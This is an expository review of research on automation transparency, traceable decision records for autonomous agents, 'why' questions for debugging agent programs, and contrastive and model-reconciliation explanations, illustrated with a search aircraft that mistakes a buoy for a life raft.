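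Comparing the two experiments suggests that people can become less complacent without becoming better judges. Among participants who got no reasons, those who could see hazards on both routes accepted far fewer wrong detours, but they also rejected more than four times as many right ones. They were about as good at telling right detours from wrong ones (*d′*) as the participants who saw less, but they leaned toward refusal rather than acceptance. They averaged 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 for the other group, a difference that counting only wrong acceptances would have missed. Accepting every detour would have given a score of 12.

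The short reason in the first experiment raised *d′* from 1.36 to 2.21, so it did more than shift people's leaning. The evidence that further detail undoes such gains is weaker, because it comes mainly from one kind of detail, the age of a report, in one of the two experiments. Bhaskara also describes an earlier experiment by Wright and others in which participants chose routes for a team of soldiers with a robot. Participants used less fuel when they could see the reasons behind the route information, but fuel use rose again when the display added predictions. Battery use did not follow this pattern. In the IMPACT experiments, however, the extra detail improved decisions. The IMPACT agent displayed what information it lacked, whereas RoboLeader displayed a number that people had to interpret themselves.

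### Transparency as a way to save effort

An operator who understands a display quickly can use the time saved to make better decisions, or she can simply check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with help from an aid that sometimes gave bad advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but each use was recorded and cost them money. The researchers gave some participants a more transparent aid than others and varied how much money was at stake in each decision.

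Participants with the more transparent aid used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no different. Higher stakes normally made people slower, and the more transparent aid removed that delay.

This could be efficiency or the beginning of complacency. The participants were no less accurate and incurred fewer penalties, so they were better off within the experiment. But an operator who gets out of the habit of checking because her display is easy to read may not notice when it leaves out something that a check would have caught.

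When more money depended on a decision, people checked more advice and rejected more of the bad advice, which is what designers hope transparency will achieve. They also found the work harder.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment on a similar task with a more favorable result. Every participant used both a less and a more transparent display. The more transparent one improved how accurately they used the advice, as well as their decision times, workload, trust and usability ratings. The two experiments' results may differ because testing each person on both displays removes much of the noise caused by differences between people. The calculator may also have mattered, since it gave Loft's participants another way to get the right answer when the display didn't provide it.

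The 2025 experiment also tested a simpler remedy. Some participants, when their trust was inappropriate, got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not improve accuracy or make the more transparent display more useful. This makes sense if the participants' problem was a lack of information, because looking harder at a sparse display would not reveal anything more, and participants with a good display may already have been checking it carefully.

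### Reactor crews and aviators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. Such operators know their equipment far better than students can after an hour or two of training. In two of the experiments, the displays showed how component-level automation worked, such as controllers, protective functions, and interlocks, which block unsafe operations. The crews performed better with these displays.

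In the third experiment, automation carried out whole operating procedures while dedicated displays showed what it was doing, and the benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to software that acts as an agent.

The results may have differed because one kind of automation is easier to check. An operator knows what a pump controller should be doing, so she can see at a glance whether it is. To judge a machine that is working through a procedure, she has to know which step it has reached, whether the conditions for that step hold and what should come next, which is close to carrying out the procedure herself. The displays also differed, so we can't tell from these experiments whether this explanation is right. But an autonomous system is more like the procedure software than like a pump controller,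 so the failed replication is the more relevant result.

The least favorable evidence comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 US Army aviators performed a set of simultaneous tasks on a computer. Software estimated each aviator's workload and used the estimate to decide when to automate a task. In half of the sessions, the display showed the state of this automation and the rationale for its actions. The researchers also varied whether the aviators could choose to hand a task over or the system took it regardless.

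The more transparent display increased workload, and the aviators monitored their systems less well. They understood the situation better, and had a better idea of what would happen next, when the display hid the automation's reasoning. Transparency did not increase their trust, but giving them a choice about the handover did. Having that choice also led them to rely on the automation more appropriately and spend less time watching a task the machine was already doing. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning by default and making it available on demand or in selected phases of flight, much like the drill-down that Zacharias had proposed.

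This result is evidence against cluttering displays, but it is weaker evidence about whether giving reasons helps people catch bad advice. The reasons were about when the aviator needed help, and aviators presumably already know roughly how busy they are. Reading the display took attention from their other tasks and gave them little to act on.

The warning is still useful because in several of the more favorable experiments, reading took almost no attention away from other tasks. In the RoboLeader simulation, for example, everything paused once a participant acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only after she accepted or rejected it, so a longer message couldn't make anyone miss a threat on the camera feed. The finding that more information didn't increase workload may not hold in a cockpit, where nothing pauses. Helldin and others, cited in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency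 and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, found that giving users of an automated target classifier information on sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved classification but increased workload and decision time.

Operators also have to divide their attention between a display and their other tasks. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied how pilots divide their attention between supervising an autopilot and other combat tasks. Participants flew in real aircraft during combat maneuvers, with autonomous agents that appeared to be in control, while working on combat-related tasks. A system designed to calibrate their attention improved their performance, reduced their workload and increased their trust. The first two results suggest that managing when pilots look at the automation may help as much as showing them more information about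 it.

### Why the reviews disagree

In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) treat the benefits of transparency as effects that can be measured and built into models of human performance. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

That is different from showing that transparency has no effect. Suppose a fuller display improves performance by 0.5 standard deviations in five experiments and worsens it by 0.3 in five others. The average is an improvement of 0.1, but the results vary so much that the plausible range for the average is about −0.2 to 0.4. An analyst couldn't conclude that transparency helps on average, even though it had a real effect in all ten experiments.

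The individual experiments vary in a similar way, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the added information helped people check the advice. In the IMPACT experiments, participants could compare the agent's reasons with messages the agent had not taken into account, and their decisions improved. RoboLeader's short reason helped people who had little other information, but its longer reasons were redundant for people who could see every hazard on the map. The age of a report was new information, but many participants didn't know how to use it. The Army's aviators had nothing to check, and neither did the controllers in MAHALO, where all the advice was workable and the amount of explanation made no significant difference.

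Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Bhaskara found that in the early studies, giving reasons generally improved performance but had inconsistent effects on trust and usability. If transparency works, its effect on trust should vary, because a clearer view should raise trust in some machines and lower it in others. The average change in trust across studies therefore mostly reflects the mix of machines the researchers built.

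The effect of participants' expertise is less clear, because no study in this group gave novices and experts the same task with the same displays. Students did well with IMPACT and reactor crews did well with component displays, but the same kinds of people gained little in the second RoboLeader experiment and the procedure experiment. An expert may need fewer reasons because she can infer them, or she may get more out of each one because she knows what it implies, as with the age of the weather map.

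The experiments also made participants' task easier than it may be with a real system. In the study by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's recommendations were often wrong, but the information displayed to support them was always accurate. When the agent cited a vehicle's speed, that speed was correct, and participants only had to notice what the agent had left out. If a machine misread its sensors, or its display misstated why it acted, the operator would be checking its advice against incorrect reasons.

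## Building systems whose decisions can be traced step by step

An operator who doubts a reason on her display needs something behind it that she can check. Engineers can provide this by making the system traceable. In a traceable system, the software keeps a linked record in which every action points to the goal it served, every goal to the beliefs that prompted it, and every belief to the sensor data it came from. Each entry has a time and, where the software calculated one, a confidence. (A "belief" here is a stored statement that the program treats as true or probable.)

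Some chains properly end in sources other than sensor data. The search aircraft got the goal of searching its lane from the operator, its threshold of 0.5 from whoever set the policy, and its weather map from a forecaster. The record should identify each source, with a date or version, because any of them could be wrong.

An ordinary log may contain the same facts without the causal links between them. For example, it might show that the aircraft detected a contact at 14:06:10 and turned at 14:06:15, but the reader has to infer that the contact caused the turn. If a low-fuel warning came between the two events, the reader can easily infer the wrong cause.

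An operator pulls information from the system when she follows the links in its record, and the system pushes information to her when it sends an alert. Zacharias and colleagues cite research by Demir and others, which found that in all-human teams, anticipating what a teammate needs to know mattered more than answering requests, and that teams that included a machine did less of both. An operator follows the links only if something has made her suspicious, so even a perfectly traceable aircraft has to alert her that it has left its lane, and its designers must decide separately what that alert should contain.

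### From sensor data to beliefs

For each detection, the record must include the image, the time, the camera's position and direction, and the detector's score and version. Without the version, nobody can repeat the calculation after a software update.

Most systems then combine several pieces of evidence, which engineers call fusion. A common method works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The software starts with the odds before it has any evidence and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the statement were true than if it were false:

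odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Suppose one in ten contacts in these waters is a life raft, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The infrared signature is 7 times as likely from a raft as from anything else, and a faint radar echo is 2.1 times as likely. The odds become 0.111 × 7 × 2.1 = 1.63, which is a probability of 0.62.

If the software stores only the 0.62, the operator can accept or doubt it but can't correct it. Storing the factors as well lets her dispute one of them. For example, she may know that a ship sank nearby an hour ago, which makes one in three a better starting estimate than one in ten. The same evidence then gives a probability of 0.88.

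Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given what the object is. Suppose a second aircraft reports a possible raft at the same position, but its report is based on the first aircraft's infrared frame. Software that counts this as new evidence multiplies by 7 again and arrives at 0.92, although the second report adds no information. The software or the operator can catch the mistake only if the record shows that both reports came from the same frame.

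Many of an autonomous system's beliefs are inferences about events that its sensors didn't observe. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes software for the simulated robot that accompanies soldiers. When a soldier shouts "Enemy sniper", one component turns the words into several statements, including that an enemy exists, is holding a sniper rifle, and isn't on the robot's team. Another component looks for events that would explain everything the robot has observed, and tries to match the unnamed enemy to a person it is already tracking. A third compares the soldiers' inferred actions with a library of known plans to work out what the squad is doing, and the robot then adopts a goal that fits.

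If the software matches the shout to the wrong person, the robot's goal may be wrong even if every later inference is reasonable. The record therefore has to distinguish what the robot observed from what it inferred, and should keep any rival interpretation that fit the evidence nearly as well.

### From beliefs to goals

A machine capable of goal reasoning can replace its own goals while it runs. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, says that this is useful when the operator isn't always available and designers can't specify the right goal for every situation in advance. The simplest version is called goal-driven autonomy. When the planner produces a plan, it also produces expectations, which are predictions of what the machine should observe after each action. As the machine carries out the plan, it repeats four steps:

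1. Compare what it observes with what it expected. Any mismatch is a discrepancy.
2. Explain the discrepancy by forming a hypothesis about its cause.
3. Form a goal that responds to that cause.
4. Rank the new goal against those already pending, and pass the chosen one to the planner.

The search aircraft expected open water and detected something warm. Its hypothesis was a life raft, the new goal was to inspect it, and this goal outranked finishing the lane. (An "explanation" in this cycle is the machine's guess about the world, not an account for the operator.)

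These steps are easy to record because the software has to produce each result anyway. Aha also describes a more detailed model, the Goal Lifecycle, which keeps a record for each goal. The record holds the goal's constraints, its current stage, the chosen plan, the plan's expected results, and any discrepancies. The operator can use such a record to check whether the aircraft has postponed its lane search or dropped it.

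A record of how the software ranked its goals should include more than their final scores. One ranking method uses a few standing aims, such as obeying the operator and conserving fuel, and gives each an urgency that changes during the mission. To score a goal, the software multiplies each aim's urgency by how well the goal serves that aim, then adds the results. If it stores only the total, the operator can't tell whether the lane search ranked below the inspection because an aim the search served had become less urgent or because the inspection served some other aim better.

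The record should also include discrepancies that the software dismissed. An operator looking for a missed raft will want to see the contact that scored 0.45 and never became a goal. But a discrepancy that the software fails to detect leaves no entry. In tests on an underwater vehicle, low-level control software misjudged the vehicle's motion and did not report that the vehicle was off course. The goal-reasoning software above it therefore had no discrepancy to explain, and a trace of its reasoning would have looked normal.

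### From goals to actions

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, programmers write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. Desires are the goals that the program may pursue, and intentions are those it is pursuing, together with the plans it has chosen for them. The aircraft might have this plan:

- Trigger: a new contact.
- Condition: the contact's rating is at least 0.5, and the chart shows no known object at its position.
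- Steps: choose a route, fly there, take a close-up image.

When something triggers several plans, the program by default takes the first one on the list whose condition holds. If that plan fails, it tries the next. The program therefore already contains the reason for each choice, and the software only has to record which beliefs satisfied the condition. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a log holds the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions, and another program picks out those that explain a given action.

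A planner assembles a new sequence of steps for each problem. The useful record here is the causal link, which connects a step that makes something true to a later step that needs it. Suppose that the aircraft climbs to 900 meters before it reaches the contact. The climb looks like a waste of fuel, but it restores the radio link, and the aircraft needs the link to send the close-up image:

climb → (radio link available) → send image

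Causal links show what each step is for, while the conditions in a BDI plan show what was true when the program chose the plan. The links also show what will go wrong if the operator removes a step. If she cancels the climb, the software can warn her that the image won't get through. A step that supports no later step and achieves no part of the goal is probably a mistake. Planners that don't use causal links can often add them afterwards by checking which later steps depend on each step's effects.

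Other systems score every option and take the best. A score is traceable if it is a sum of qualities that mean something to the operator. Suppose the aircraft's planner minimizes

cost = minutes of flight + 200 × probability of damage

The northern route takes nine minutes with a 0.5% chance of damage, so it has a penalty of 10. The southern route takes six minutes, but the squall raises the chance of damage to 5%, so it has a penalty of 16. Without the squall, the southern route would have a penalty of 7 and be the better choice.

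The factor of 200 is a value judgment that makes each percentage point of risk to the aircraft equal to two minutes of delay. If a percentage point counted for less than 40 seconds, the planner would take the southern route despite the squall. A coordinator who thinks there are people in the water may well prefer that, but she can say so only if the record separates the qualities from their weights.

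*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) presents software that turns such scores into comparisons. It finds an alternative by rerunning the planner with a limit on one quality, such as a shorter travel time, and minimizing the rest. It reports what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and that the gain isn't worth the loss by the planner's criteria. The limit must require a real improvement, because an alternative that is two seconds faster shows little about the trade-off.

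Garlan's group tested this by asking 99 people whether a robot's route through a building was the best one for the priorities they had been given. The robot's own priorities were hidden and sometimes differed from theirs. The odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high for people who saw the comparison as for those who saw only the route and its expected results. Without the comparison, people tended to agree with the robot even when its priorities didn't match theirs. The comparison therefore helped with the kind of error that a total score conceals. But the participants had explicit priorities to check the route against, which an operator may not have.

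### Asking the record why

A complete record of even a short mission is too long to read, so the operator needs a way to search it by asking questions. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed answering "why" questions about agent programs using the beliefs and goals behind their actions. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, turned this idea into a precise procedure for BDI programs written in the AgentSpeak language.

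The procedure relies on a trace in which each step has a number, the beliefs before and after it where it changed them, and a note of whether it succeeded. Each time an event triggers a choice of plans, the trace also stores the plans that could have handled it. Winikoff defines an explanation of an action as an earlier point where a different choice would have prevented it. Most actions have many such points, so the procedure reports the nearest and lets the user ask again. In outline, it works like this:

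1. Find the step or belief that the question is about. If the step never happened, or the program never held the belief, say so.
2. For "Why did you do this?", find the plan that contained the step. Report the event that triggered the plan, the condition that allowed it, why the program didn't use the plans listed before it (their conditions were false, or it tried them and they failed), and why the preceding steps succeeded.
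3. For "Why did you believe this?", search backward for the step that most recently made it true. Report that step, and anything else that already had to be true for the step to have this effect. If the belief had been there from the start, report that.
4. For "Why didn't you do that instead?", find the plan that contained the missing step. Report that its condition was false, that it failed before reaching the step, or that another plan succeeded first.
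5. For "Why didn't you believe that?", report what made it false. If it was never true, look for steps that would have made it true, and report why they didn't happen.
6. Let the user select any part of the answer and ask about it in turn. The questions end at the program's initial beliefs and the goal the user gave it.

Winikoff demonstrates the procedure on a simulated robot that delivers colored blocks. The robot tried to pick up a blue block while already holding another. When asked why, the software reported the condition of the plan it was following, which included not holding block b2. When asked why it believed that, it reported that this had been true since the start. This was true but irrelevant, because the robot was holding block b3. It took four questions to find the error, which was that the programmer had written "not holding this block" instead of "not holding any block".

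There is good evidence that such questions help programmers. Winikoff cites Ko and Myers's studies of the Whyline, a similar tool for ordinary programs. In one study, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight. In another, novices who used it were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. But those users were looking for faults in code with the program stopped, while an operator has to decide what to do about a machine that is still moving, and may not know how the machine's plans work.

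Koeman, Dennis and colleagues adapted the procedure for such users in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*. Their software translates the program's symbols into English with a dictionary written for each application. Its explanations stop at the reason for choosing a plan or taking on an intention, unless the user clicks to go further. They also leave out the success of the preceding steps, which the researchers thought end users wouldn't count as part of an explanation. A robot may work on several goals in turn, so the software numbers each intention to avoid explaining an action by a plan that served a different goal.

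They tried it on a program that guides an unpiloted aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a path based on wind and tolerance for risk. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to the intended users, who had not yet tried them. The prototype also couldn't answer "why not" questions. This is a serious gap because an operator shown a nine-minute route is likely to ask first why the aircraft didn't take the six-minute one.

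### Drilling down to a buoy

Suppose that the search aircraft keeps a full record, and that its operator has just received an alert that it has left its lane to inspect a contact. The relevant entries, starting with the latest, are these:

| Time | Entry | Confidence | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06:15 | Action: take northern route, 9 minutes | 0.5% chance of damage | Inspection goal; rejected southern route; weather map of 13:16 |
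| 14:06:13 | Goal: inspect contact 31; suspend lane search | – | Raft estimate; threshold of 0.5 |
| 14:06:12 | Belief: contact 31 is a life raft | 0.62 | Starting estimate of 0.10; infrared detection; radar echo; chart search |
| 14:06:11 | Chart search: no known object within 200 meters | – | Chart edition of March |
| 14:06:10 | Detection: warm object about 3 meters across | Likelihood ratio of 7 | Infrared frame; detector version |

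She opens the route first because it looks odd, and finds the rejected southern route, the squall and the 50-minute-old map. The squall may have moved on, but the route matters only if the contact is worth visiting, so she opens the goal. The goal depends on the estimate of 0.62, which is above the threshold. She opens the estimate and then the infrared frame, which shows a warm, compact shape with no visible detail. It could be a raft or something that has been in the sun all day.

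The remaining entry is the chart search. The aircraft found no known object nearby, but it searched the March edition of the chart. The operator's chart, corrected in June, shows a navigation buoy 40 meters from the contact.

She can now work out roughly what the estimate should have been. Suppose a contact this close to a charted buoy is 50 times less likely if it is a raft than if it isn't. The odds of a raft then fall from 1.63 to 0.033, a probability of about 3%. If abandoning a real raft is 20 times as bad as a wasted detour, as in the earlier example, the detour is worthwhile unless the chance of a false contact exceeds about 95%. That chance is now about 97%, so she should send the aircraft back to its lane. The decision is close, though. People in the water do sometimes hold on to buoys, so the factor could be lower than 50, and at 30 the detour would still be worthwhile.

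The best correction is to add the buoy to the aircraft's chart. The software can then recalculate the estimate and reconsider the goal, and the aircraft won't turn aside for the same buoy on its next pass. If the operator only cancels the goal, the false belief remains.

The record contains no entry about a buoy because the aircraft had no information about one. The operator found the problem through a recorded search that returned nothing. A record of only the facts that contributed to the decision would have omitted that search. She would then have had a complete account of the aircraft's reasoning, with no sign that information was missing. The block-carrying robot's error was found in a similar way, through a negative condition that had been true since the start.

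Hindriks and Winikoff also disagreed about negative beliefs. Hindriks treated "Why didn't you believe there was a buoy?" as the same question as "Why did you believe there was no buoy?" Winikoff objected that a belief may be missing because something that should have happened didn't. In the aircraft's case, the belief was missing because nobody had loaded the June chart.

### Rules, replays and learned components

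Programs that report their own reasoning are about as old as expert systems, which apply specialists' rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used.

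William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, found that these traces left out the reasons for the rules. For example, MYCIN could display a rule advising against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but not the reason for it, which is that the drug permanently stains developing teeth. A doctor who knew the reason could decide to break the rule if a child's life was at risk. Similarly, the search aircraft's record can show that it applied a threshold of 0.5, but unless someone also wrote down why they chose that value, the operator can't tell when it is safe to ignore the threshold.

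Debrief, which W. Lewis Johnson described in 1994, explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots. It recalled the situation in which a pilot had made a decision, then replayed the decision with changes to the situation to find out which few of the many details had mattered. For example, if the pilot would have turned back with or without a second enemy aircraft, that aircraft wasn't the reason for turning back.

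Replay works only if the same inputs produce the same decision. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker point out in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* that agent programs often choose at random among equal options, and that the timing of agents running together varies between runs. A replay may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the detail that changed.

Newer designs have to accommodate components that learned from data and have no rules to display. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* proposes giving each component its own recorder and its own explaining program, behind a single interface. One component's answer can include a confidence level and a link to another component. In Winikoff's example, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. The first answer is that a car was close behind and no other maneuver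 was possible. Following that answer back, the investigator finds that the image classifier failed to recognize the pedestrian as a person because of packages the pedestrian was carrying.

A decision is harder to trace when several components share it. The car's sensing component may rule out braking because of the car behind, its rules may forbid a lane change, and its planner may pick the least bad option left. Winikoff leaves open which component should account for the failure to stop. "Why not" questions are even harder to answer, since there may be no record of an option that no component considered.

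Developers can build agents based on language models in the same way. The model only proposes the next step, while ordinary software stores the goals, checks whether each proposed action is permitted, and records every tool the model uses, with the input and the result. An operator can then see what information the model had and what it did with it, although the record doesn't show why it proposed one step rather than another. The model can also write out its reasons, but these may not be the real ones.

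### What traceability costs

Much of the engineering effort goes into making the record readable. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues had to add recording to the software that runs the agents and write a dictionary for each application. When they switched on recording for a second programming language without this extra work, they got a clear record of events, but much of it was in raw code. Programmers also have to keep all of this up to date. If they change a plan but not its dictionary description, the operator will read an account of the old plan.

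Recording itself can add little overhead. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* tested four agents that controlled characters in a fast-moving video game, and varied how much the software stored. The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's figures.

| What the software records | Decision cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per agent per minute | Storage per agent for 8 hours |
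|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | – | – |
| Incoming events only | 3,266 | 2 MB | 1 GB |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 4 MB | 1.9 GB |
| The same, with links to the program's code | 2,937 | 5 MB | 2.4 GB |
| The agent's full state every time | 316 | 390 MB | 187 GB |

Storing the full state each time cut the number of decisions by 90%, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft. Storing only the changes cut it by about 10%, and the software could reconstruct any earlier state by applying the changes in order. Going back through a one-minute run took about half a second.

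These figures don't include raw sensor data. An infrared camera with 640 by 512 pixels, 16 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 1.2 GB a minute before compression, more than 200 times as much as the decision record. Keeping only the frames in which the software detected something would reduce the volume and still allow investigation of false alarms like the buoy, but not of a raft that the detector missed.

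A record that investigators will rely on must also be safe from tampering. Winikoff suggests encryption or separate hardware, which adds further expense.

Traceability can also reduce performance if it restricts how the machine makes decisions. Recording a route optimizer's steps doesn't make its routes worse, but replacing the optimizer with a short list of rules that people can follow might. The loss depends on the task. Hand-written rules may be adequate for choosing among five goals, but they are much worse than neural networks at recognizing objects in images. It therefore makes sense to use explicit rules for goals and permissions, and learned components for perception.

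Reading the record also takes time. If each of the five layers takes ten seconds, the operator needs nearly a minute to discover the buoy. That delay is acceptable because the aircraft needs nine minutes to reach the contact and can turn back at any point. But if she supervises nine aircraft and each makes a detour every ten minutes, she will have about one record a minute to check and little time for anything else. If an aircraft swerves to avoid a bird, the maneuver is over before she can open the first layer. For decisions that fast, the record is useful mainly to designers and investigators.

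In the search aircraft, the trace stops at the infrared detector, whose calculations contain no reasons a person could read. Winikoff suggests that an explaining program could give the component variants of an image, much as Debrief replayed decisions. If covering the edge of the warm shape changes the score and covering the waves doesn't, the operator at least knows which part of the frame mattered. The designers can also link the likelihood ratio of 7 to the tests that produced it, including how often the detector mistook buoys for rafts. These results would help her decide how much weight to give the score, though they wouldn't show her how the detector reached it.

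## From a trace to an explanation

To find the buoy, the operator had to open several entries in the aircraft's record and realize that a chart search with no result might matter. If she had been in a hurry, she might have stopped at the old weather map. A full record can contain the answers to hundreds of questions, but she needed only one. An explanation is a selection from the record, so a person or a program has to decide what to leave out.

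*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another, suggests how to decide. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event; they want a few causes, and which ones depends on what they had expected to happen instead, which researchers call the foil. Suppose the operator asks why the aircraft took the northern route. If she expected it to take the southern one, the answer is the squall. If she expected it to stay in its lane, the answer is the possible life raft, and the squall is irrelevant.

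Researchers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that the answer should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of what didn't. The infrared detection can't explain the choice between the two routes because the aircraft would have had the same reason to fly either one. Contrastive questions are also easier to answer because, as Miller, Howe and Sonenberg point out in *Explainable AI* (2017), the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

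In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people about machine-made plans and classified 151 (about 90%) as contrastive. But half of those 151 only asked why the plan included a certain action, and the researchers treated leaving it out as the alternative. The share of questions in which people had a particular alternative in mind may be much lower than 90%.

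### What an agent should be able to explain

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, listed what a machine must be able to do to account for its own behavior. They had in mind a robot that carries out a long mission with little human contact and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. It needs four abilities:

- It can explain its planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it chose the one it did.
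- It can report what it did, in more or less detail, and connect its actions to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request, it can also suggest what would have worked better in hindsight, and what it would have done in other circumstances.
- It can put all this in terms that people use, such as beliefs, goals and activities, with a summary first and the details on request.

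A good record covers most of the second ability and part of the first and third. But no record shows what the machine would have done in circumstances that never arose, or how an alternative it never evaluated would have turned out. The software has to run the planner again to answer those questions.

### Replanning with the operator's alternative

Garlan's software, described earlier, reran the planner to find an alternative for comparison, but it chose the alternative itself. Krarup and colleagues let the user choose. Their method works like this:

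1. The user asks a contrastive question, such as "Why the northern route rather than the southern one?"
2. The software turns the alternative into a constraint, φ. Here φ is "the plan uses the southern route".
3. It adds φ to the original planning problem, Π. Every plan for the new problem, written Π × φ, is also a plan for Π, but one that satisfies φ.
4. The same planner solves the new problem, and a separate program checks that the result is valid for the original one.
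5. The display shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences. The user can then add another constraint.

With the figures used earlier, the operator would see that her route saves three minutes but is ten times as likely as the planner's to damage the aircraft. If she thinks saving three minutes is worth that risk, she can overrule the planner.

The method can also reveal side effects that the user hadn't thought of. In one of the paper's examples, two robots store pallets in a warehouse, and the plan takes 20 minutes. A user asks why one robot prepares a shelf when it does, rather than at least eight minutes later. A plan with that delay takes 27.5 minutes because the other robot can't bring its pallet to the shelf until the first has prepared it and moved out of the way.

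Sometimes the user's alternative turns out to be better. Planners often return a good plan because finding the best one would take too long, and a constraint can direct the search to a part of the problem it had not explored. In tests with randomly generated questions on harder problems, many of the new plans were better than the originals. The typical question added less than four seconds to the planning time. But for 86 of 840 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit of a few minutes, and in those cases the user can't tell whether the alternative is impossible or just hard to plan for.

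In one study, 20 people used the system to understand the warehouse plan, half with the differences between the two plans highlighted and half without. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported significance level is far too strong for 20 people, and the test seems to have counted every answer as if it came from a different person. The study did not test what people had learned. Some participants wanted more than a comparison, and one asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action. Likewise, the comparison of the search aircraft's two routes shows that the southern one is riskier but not that a squall is the reason.

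A constraint can only rule plans out. The operator can insist on the southern route, but she can't use a constraint to tell the planner that the squall has gone, because that would change the facts the plans are based on. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the method to problems that mix discrete choices with continuously changing quantities, such as an aircraft's fuel, but it also works by adding constraints and replanning.

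### Correcting the operator's model

An operator and an aircraft with the same information and priorities would usually prefer the same route. When a plan surprises the operator, she and the aircraft probably differ about the facts, and telling her the fact she is missing may be enough to explain the plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a search problem in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

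Let *Mₐ* be the aircraft's model of the problem and *Mₒ* the operator's. Each is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goals, and the conditions, effects and costs of every action. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π according to model *M*, and let *B*(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The aircraft's plan needs explaining when it is the best plan in the aircraft's model but not in the operator's:

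*C*(π, *Mₐ*) = *B*(*Mₐ*), but *C*(π, *Mₒ*) > *B*(*Mₒ*)

An explanation is a set of corrections, *E*, each of which makes the operator's model agree with the aircraft's on one more point. The software looks for the smallest *E* that makes the aircraft's plan the best one in her corrected model:

*C*(π, *Mₒ* + *E*) = *B*(*Mₒ* + *E*)

Suppose the squall is missing from the operator's map. Using the planner's scoring of time and risk, she would give the southern route a penalty of 7 and the northern route a penalty of 10, so the aircraft's choice of the northern route looks like a mistake. Adding the squall raises the southern route's penalty to 16, which makes the northern route the best. Telling her about the squall is therefore enough to explain the choice, even if her map differs from the aircraft's in a dozen other ways.

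Unlike replanning with constraints, this method can work when the operator hasn't named an alternative. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the approach, starts from the question "Why this plan?" The answer has to show that the plan is better than every other plan in the person's model. If the operator names the southern route, the explanation only has to compare the plan with that route, and may be shorter.

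The smallest explanation isn't always the best. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. For someone who knows none of this, "it must tuck in its arm before moving" is enough to justify the plan. But if they later learn that the robot must also crouch, and still don't know that tucking in its arm makes it do so, the plan will seem to be missing a step. A slightly longer explanation, that the robot must crouch to move and that tucking in its arm makes it crouch, would remain valid whatever else they learned. There may also be several smallest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some more than others, even when the explanations are equivalent in theory.

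The search can also be slow. The 2017 software took between 2 and 19 seconds to find the smallest explanation when the two models differed in three ways, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The aircraft will reach the contact in nine minutes, so its software might have to give an approximate answer.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had changed the map. In the first part, 22 people played the robot and justified a route by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Most of those who had to use as little information as possible gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections, while most of the others listed every difference between the maps.

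Then 27 people played the commander. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether the robot's route was the best possible, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested one usually judged correctly. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because people had to apply what they had learned. But the robot's map was always right, and whenever it gave a complete explanation, its route was the best. A participant who accepted every such explanation without thinking would have scored perfectly.

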